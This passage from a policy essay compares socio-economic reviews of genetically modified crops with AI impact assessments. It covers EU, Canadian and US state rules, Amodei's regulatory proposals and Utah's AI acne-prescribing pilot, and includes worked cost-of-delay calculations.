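Several economists have estimated the cost of delaying approval. Vijesh Krishna and Matin Qaim estimated in 2008 that Bt brinjal hybrids would be worth about $108 million a year to India. They combined field trial results with a survey of farmers, projected how many would adopt the seed, and used a market model to calculate the effect on prices. Consumers would receive a large share of the gain through cheaper brinjal, while farmers and the seed company, Mahyco, would share the rest. Mahyco supplied the trial data and stood to gain from a favorable result. The estimate also depends on farmers adopting the seed as projected and on shoppers buying the fruit as readily as before.

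Later evidence from Bangladesh, which approved Bt brinjal in 2013, makes a substantial benefit plausible. Researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute ran a randomised trial with about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages during the 2017–18 season. Farmers in half the villages received Bt seed, and those in the other half received a conventional version of the same variety. The institute reported yields about 42% higher with the Bt seed and pesticide costs about 47% lower. The United States Agency for International Development paid for the trial and had also supported the crop's development, but random assignment makes it harder for a sponsor to bias the comparison. The trial covered only one season and did not measure how prices would change if every farmer switched.

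The largest claims concern Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the rice's delay. They reasoned that a rational government would have kept the rice out only if it perceived costs of at least $199 million a year from allowing it. This second figure measures how strong the opposition would have to be to explain the delay, not actual harm.

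Both results are based on the assumption that the rice was ready in the early 2000s and that regulation or opposition held it back. Critics, including the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone, argue that the plants were a large part of the problem. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding the rice, acknowledged that its leading version yielded less than comparable local varieties. Farmers would not yet have wanted to plant such a crop, so the estimate attributes too much of the loss to regulation.

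Wesseler, Zilberman and two colleagues made a more modest estimate in 2017 for a cowpea that resists pod-boring insects. They found that a one-year delay in Nigeria would cost between $33 million and $46 million and lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. The money figures are easier to trust than the thirtyfold range in deaths, which is so wide because little is known about how much a larger cowpea harvest would improve nutrition and how many lives that would save. Jennifer Thomson, one of the co-authors, has developed genetically modified maize and has long argued for modified crops in Africa.

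None of these studies isolates the cost of a socio-economic review. They estimate the cost of the whole delay, whatever caused it, and a review of farm incomes that ran alongside the safety assessment might not lengthen the delay. The studies are most useful for estimating the benefit lost in each year of delay, which anyone can multiply by the extra time a proposed review would take.

### Losses that a safety review would miss

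Lost export markets are the best-documented harm of this kind. In 2010 American regulators cleared Viptera, a maize sold by the Swiss company Syngenta, and farmers began planting it before China had approved it. China started rejecting American cargoes in November 2013 and did not approve the maize until December 2014. The National Grain and Feed Association, which represents grain traders, estimated the industry's losses at between $1 billion and $2.9 billion. The traders had reason to choose a high figure, and a record harvest was also pushing prices down. Syngenta denied wrongdoing but later agreed to pay $1.51 billion to settle the claims of farmers and others. No safety test could have predicted these losses, because nothing was wrong with the maize, but a market review like Argentina's would have revealed the danger.

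A product can cause a similar loss years after it is withdrawn. Canada approved a modified flax called Triffid in the 1990s, and growers had it withdrawn in 2001 because they feared losing European customers. In 2009 European laboratories found traces of it in Canadian flax, and the trade collapsed for a time. Camille Ryan and Stuart Smyth put the cost of testing, lost sales and other disruption at about C$29 million. Smyth, who also co-wrote the 2013 article on trade agreements, later held a research chair with funding from seed and pesticide companies. Such a connection would more likely lead an author to play down the loss than to exaggerate it.

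In 2006, traces of an unapproved genetically modified rice belonging to Bayer turned up in the American commercial supply. American authorities saw no danger to health, but importers restricted American rice or demanded tests. A report commissioned by Greenpeace put the worldwide cost at between $741 million and $1.285 billion. Because Greenpeace opposes modified crops, this estimate needs independent support. Bayer's 2011 agreement to pay American growers up to $750 million provides some. The case is weaker evidence for a wider review before approval, though, because the variety escaped from field trials and nobody had applied to sell it.

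Neighbours can lose money even when exports are unaffected. In 2010, genetically modified canola blew from a farm in Western Australia onto the land of Steve Marsh, an organic farmer, and his certifier withdrew organic status from about 70% of his farm. Both sides agreed that he had lost A$85,000, but the courts held that his neighbour did not have to pay. The trial judge thought the certifier had misapplied its own rules. The loss was serious for Marsh's farm, though small by national standards, and had little to do with biological diversity, so a regulator using the narrow reading could not have counted it.

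Better rules on buffer zones or compensation might have dealt with Marsh's case at a lower economic cost than refusing to approve the crop. Seed companies can also avoid many of the export losses, without a refusal, by delaying sales until the main importing countries approve the crop. The case for a wider review is strongest when the review leads to conditions like these, because the country then keeps most of the crop's benefits.

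### A hypothetical calculation

Suppose a modified crop would produce benefits worth $100 million a year forever, with the first $100 million arriving one year after approval. Because money later is worth less than money now, the example discounts future benefits by 5% a year. The numbers are invented for illustration, though $100 million is close to Krishna and Qaim's estimate for brinjal.

With approval today, the whole stream is worth

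$100 million ÷ 0.05 = $2,000 million.

A review that delays approval by three years pushes every payment back by three years. The stream is then worth

$2,000 million ÷ 1.05³ ≈ $1,728 million.

The delay therefore costs about $272 million, which is also the present value of the three lost payments. The review pays for itself only if the present value of the losses it is expected to avert exceeds $272 million plus the reviewers' salaries.

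The expected loss depends on the probability of a loss as well as its size. If there is a 10% chance of a serious loss, and the review would always detect the danger and prevent it with a simple condition, the loss would have to exceed about $2,720 million, far more than the Viptera settlement. If the only remedy is refusal, the threshold rises to about $4,450 million, because the country also gives up the crop's benefits whenever the review finds the danger.

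The cost depends more on the length of the delay than on the discount rate. Raising the rate from 5% to 10% halves the crop's value to $1,000 million, but a three-year delay still costs about $249 million. At the original 5%, a one-year delay costs about $95 million. A review that finishes no later than the safety assessment adds no delay, so the only cost is that of doing the review.

The calculation also counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. If city shoppers gain $100 million a year through lower prices while poor growers lose $20 million, the result is a net gain of $80 million, which does not show the growers' loss. A government may reasonably give that loss more weight, but the discount rate does not determine how much more.

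## Whether AI impact assessments should reach beyond technical safety

Few AI laws require anyone to work out who gains and who loses from a new system. Where a law does require an impact assessment that covers social effects, the result is usually a report. The main proposals to let a government block an AI system concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

### What current instruments cover

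| Instrument and status in late 2026 | Trigger | Effects covered | Who assesses | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment; applies from 2 December 2027 | First use of a high-risk system by a public body, a provider of public services, or certain lenders and insurers | Harm to the fundamental rights of people affected | The organisation using the system | None in the assessment article |
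| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment; in force | A federal department automates an administrative decision | Rights, health, economic interests, ecosystems | The department | Internal approval for the highest-impact systems |
| Council of Europe's HUDERIA; non-binding | Voluntary use | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Any public or private body | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act; in force | A product or service uses "high-impact" AI | Fundamental rights | The business offering it | None attached to the assessment |
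| California's SB 53; in force | A large developer builds a frontier model | Catastrophic harm | The developer | None; reports and fines |
| New York's RAISE Act; from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Severe harm | The developer | None; reports and fines |
| Illinois's SB 315; from the start of 2027 | As in California | Severe harm | The developer, with an outside auditor from 2028 | None; reports and audits |

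The European Union's version is the closest to a social review of a particular use. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which are those on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, such as deciding on welfare benefits. Under the Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 27*, a welfare office must first describe how and how often it will use such a system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will supervise it and how people can complain. The office then sends the results to the national authority that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not let that authority refuse permission, although other articles let it restrict a system it finds dangerous. Most private employers are exempt. For example, a supermarket chain that screens job applicants with a high-risk system does not have to assess it, because the chain is neither a public body nor a provider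 of public services.

The duty has not started yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European Digital Rights and eight other civil society groups, warns that the delay encourages companies to sell early, because systems already on the market may avoid the obligations unless they are substantially modified. The groups also fear that organisations will reuse their data protection paperwork in place of a full assessment. They want the assessment to consider access to services, power imbalances and working conditions. Such an assessment would still be about rights, so a worker could use it to challenge unfair treatment by a scheduling system,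 but would find it harder to object to losing a job because the system works well.

Canada goes further on economic effects, but only for its own government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete and publish an assessment before putting an automated decision system into production. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The levels take account of the economic interests of people, businesses and communities. Departments need a peer review for systems at level 2 or above, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Draft guidance in the government's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* adds a requirement for specific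 Treasury Board authority at level 4. The voluntary Guidance on biosafety has no such thresholds. However, a department that scores its own project has a reason to score it low.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* sets out a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It describes the method as guidance that states may adapt, and the organisation approved the last part in February 2026. South Korea's law, in force since 22 January 2026, is only slightly firmer. Businesses that use AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending must make an effort to assess the technology's effects on fundamental rights beforehand, and public bodies should favour assessed products when buying.

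The American state laws apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state and foreign rules share measures such as risk assessments and published safety plans for a set of severe harms. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a model put 100,000 people out of work, the job losses would not meet this definition, because lost wages are not property damage.

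### What Amodei would let a government block

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a much stronger power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation. The government could stop commercial releases, training and internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Government agencies or licensed testers would first examine the model for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. "Unacceptable risk" might include mass unemployment, but none of the tests Amodei lists would measure it.

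A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October was narrower. It allowed AI models to be blocked only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in where the limits are set.

Amodei does take job losses seriously, but *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) announced separate proposals for testing models and for job displacement. The job displacement proposal includes wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Most developed countries took a similar position in the biosafety negotiations.

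### The case for a wider scope

An insurer might buy a system that settles simple claims without error. The system would pass every technical test, and because it worked so well, the insurer could dismiss most of its claims staff. Further testing would not reveal these job losses, and a better system would increase them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who considers Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate, makes the related point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, "leaving the economic and social impacts".

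Market concentration is harder to notice when buying a system. Each insurer may sensibly choose the best claims system, but if they all choose the same supplier, that supplier can later raise its prices. A sale may also harm people who have no part in it. When a landlord buys software that ranks tenants, an applicant it ranks wrongly may spend weeks looking for another home, while the landlord and the supplier lose little.

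Several proposals would measure AI's effects on work. In 2023 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, published voluntary guidelines with a tool for assessing the impact on jobs. In November 2025 US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report the jobs they cut because of AI.

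The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley introduced with Richard Blumenthal two months earlier, is closer to Article 26 because it combines a wide scope with a condition on deployment. The harms it covers include damage to competition and labour markets as well as loss of control. Developers would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme to deploy the most advanced systems, but they would not need a good result.

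### Objections and replies

In his June essay, Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek and notes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated economic trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. A wide criterion such as "benefit to society" adds to the problem, because a developer cannot know what evidence would meet it. Regulators can ask narrower questions, although choosing them is still a political decision. Argentina asked only whether Brazil would buy its modified wheat. Regulators could likewise ask the insurer how many claims staff will lose their jobs within a year and what it will offer them.

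Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for maize, because a developer may replace a model before a nine-month review ends. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require a federal evaluation before release but let developers go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. The institute notes that the requirement's strength depends on the evaluator's staffing. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a government's failure to respond does not count as consent. Letting developers go ahead after a missed deadline is easier to defend for social effects than for weapons risks. Job losses usually build up over months, which gives a government time to add conditions, but nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once they have spread.

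The objection about protectionism comes mainly from the United States. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies. Outside the United States and China, a review of market effects would fall largely on foreign developers, so it is reasonable to suspect protectionism. A government can reduce that suspicion by regulating how AI is used and treating all suppliers alike, for example by requiring any employer that replaces staff with software to give notice and pay for retraining.

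A wider review could also draw attention away from severe risks. Amodei recalls fearing in 2023 and 2024 that early legislation would create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and miss the most important dangers. He was writing about safety rules, but a long questionnaire on social effects could cause the same problems. The best answer is to have separate institutions review social effects and safety, because a labour ministry can study job losses without taking staff away from testing models for biological risks. Legislators and company managers would still have to divide their time.

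The last objection is the hardest to answer when assessing a single model. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Even if AI caused the whole fall, nobody could tell how much each model contributed, and refusing to approve one would send employers to another. Amodei's wage insurance would help these workers without anyone having to identify the model responsible. Supporters of assessment can reply that governments need figures from individual employers to know whom to help. That is a good reason to have employers report job losses, but a weak reason to refuse a model.

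### How far an AI model resembles a modified organism

A biosafety regulator usually knows what a modified plant is for. Insect-resistant maize, for example, kills certain insects, and researchers can grow it beside a conventional variety and compare the harvests. A general-purpose AI model, however, can draft contracts, teach algebra and write software, and its developer does not know which of these uses will spread. Any forecast of its effect on employment would therefore depend mostly on guesses about how customers will use it.

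Maize also arrives as a shipment, so the importing country can decide whether to let it in. People can use an online model hosted abroad the day it is released. A government can block access, but it has more control over the hospitals, banks and employers within its borders.

Updates to an AI system are less of a problem for assessing its social effects than for assessing its safety. A new version may have a dangerous ability that the old one lacked, so testers have to start again. But an insurer that has replaced its claims staff will not rehire them when the supplier updates the software. The European and Canadian rules require organisations to revise an assessment when relevant facts change, which seems enough for most social effects.

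A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall every copy, just as Canada's growers could not recall every trace of Triffid flax. This similarity supports testing the model before release for abilities that would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

Biosafety law distinguishes between uses of the same crop, treating maize seed differently from maize grain. A similar division suits AI. A national evaluator can test whether a model helps people make weapons, while sector authorities review its use in lending or medicine, where they can identify the people affected. Approving uses works best where people already need a licence. Nobody needs one to write advertisements, so a government that wanted to approve AI for that purpose would have to create a new permit, which would cause delay. Market concentration among AI developers fits neither kind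 of approval and is better left to competition authorities.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Patients pay $4.99 a month, upload photographs of their faces and report their progress each week, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the company's clinicians handle anything else.

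The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) approves a specific use of AI rather than a model, relaxing the rules for twelve months and only for the service Nolla described. Nolla may not disclaim liability for harm from the system's output or sell patients' data, and all parties must sign any change to the safety protocol. Utah could set these conditions because practising medicine there already requires a licence.

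Physicians review the prescriptions in three stages. For the first 100 patients, they check each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second stage, they review prescriptions after the system has issued them. KSL reports that this stage covers about 500 more patients, while Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that it ends at the 500th patient overall. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

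This review tests whether a physician agrees that the treatment suits the patient. The number of prescriptions reviewed limits what it can establish. Suppose physicians find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of this result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate just below 3% would remain plausible. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, a rate just below about 0.6% would remain plausible by the same standard. Both calculations assume that physicians notice every error, that later patients resemble the early ones and that the company does not change the system.

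Utah's reasons for the pilot are largely social and economic. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, cited a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. But his examples of what goes in the company's monthly reports were the number of patients and the outcomes observed. MeriTalk SLG reports that an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, would measure patient access, satisfaction, workflow and cost as well as safety. A socio-economic review of the acne service could start from those measures.

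On access, reviewers would check whether patients get treatment sooner and whether those who enrol would otherwise have gone without it. Medical Economics (2026) cites Doctronic's figure that new patients in major American cities wait about 26 days on average, but that is a poor baseline for acne patients in Utah. A better study would offer the service immediately to a random half of new applicants and to the rest three months later, then compare how many in each group had received treatment and how their skin had changed. It should also record where patients live, since a service that mainly attracts people in Salt Lake City would do little for rural areas.

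The subscription costs about $60 a year. To find out whether patients save money, reviewers would need to add the price of the medicine and any later clinic visits to that fee, then compare the total with what similar patients and their insurers pay for ordinary care. They should repeat the comparison after the pilot, because a company may charge less while looking for customers.

The effects on clinics are the hardest to judge. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, argues that dermatologists relieved of simple acne cases could spend more time on melanoma. Reviewers could use appointment records to check whether waits for suspected cancers fall. But a small clinic may depend on income from simple visits. A hypothetical clinic that charged $120 a visit and lost 100 acne visits a year would lose $12,000 in annual income. A pilot with a few hundred patients across a state is too small to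 detect such losses, so reviewers would have to wait until it expanded and then use insurance claims from many clinics.

Physicians' evidence would be essential, but they also have an interest in the result. Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* recounts that associations of physicians and pharmacists objected to the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of the 14 members of the state medical board also sent a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Their safety concerns may be justified. But a criterion that counted every clinic's lost income would also let them oppose a competitor simply for charging less.

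The review should give more weight to what patients lose than to what clinics lose. If a town's only clinic had to close, people with diabetes or a broken wrist would have to travel further, although they had never used the acne service. In that case, the state could subsidise the clinic and let acne patients keep the cheaper prescriptions.
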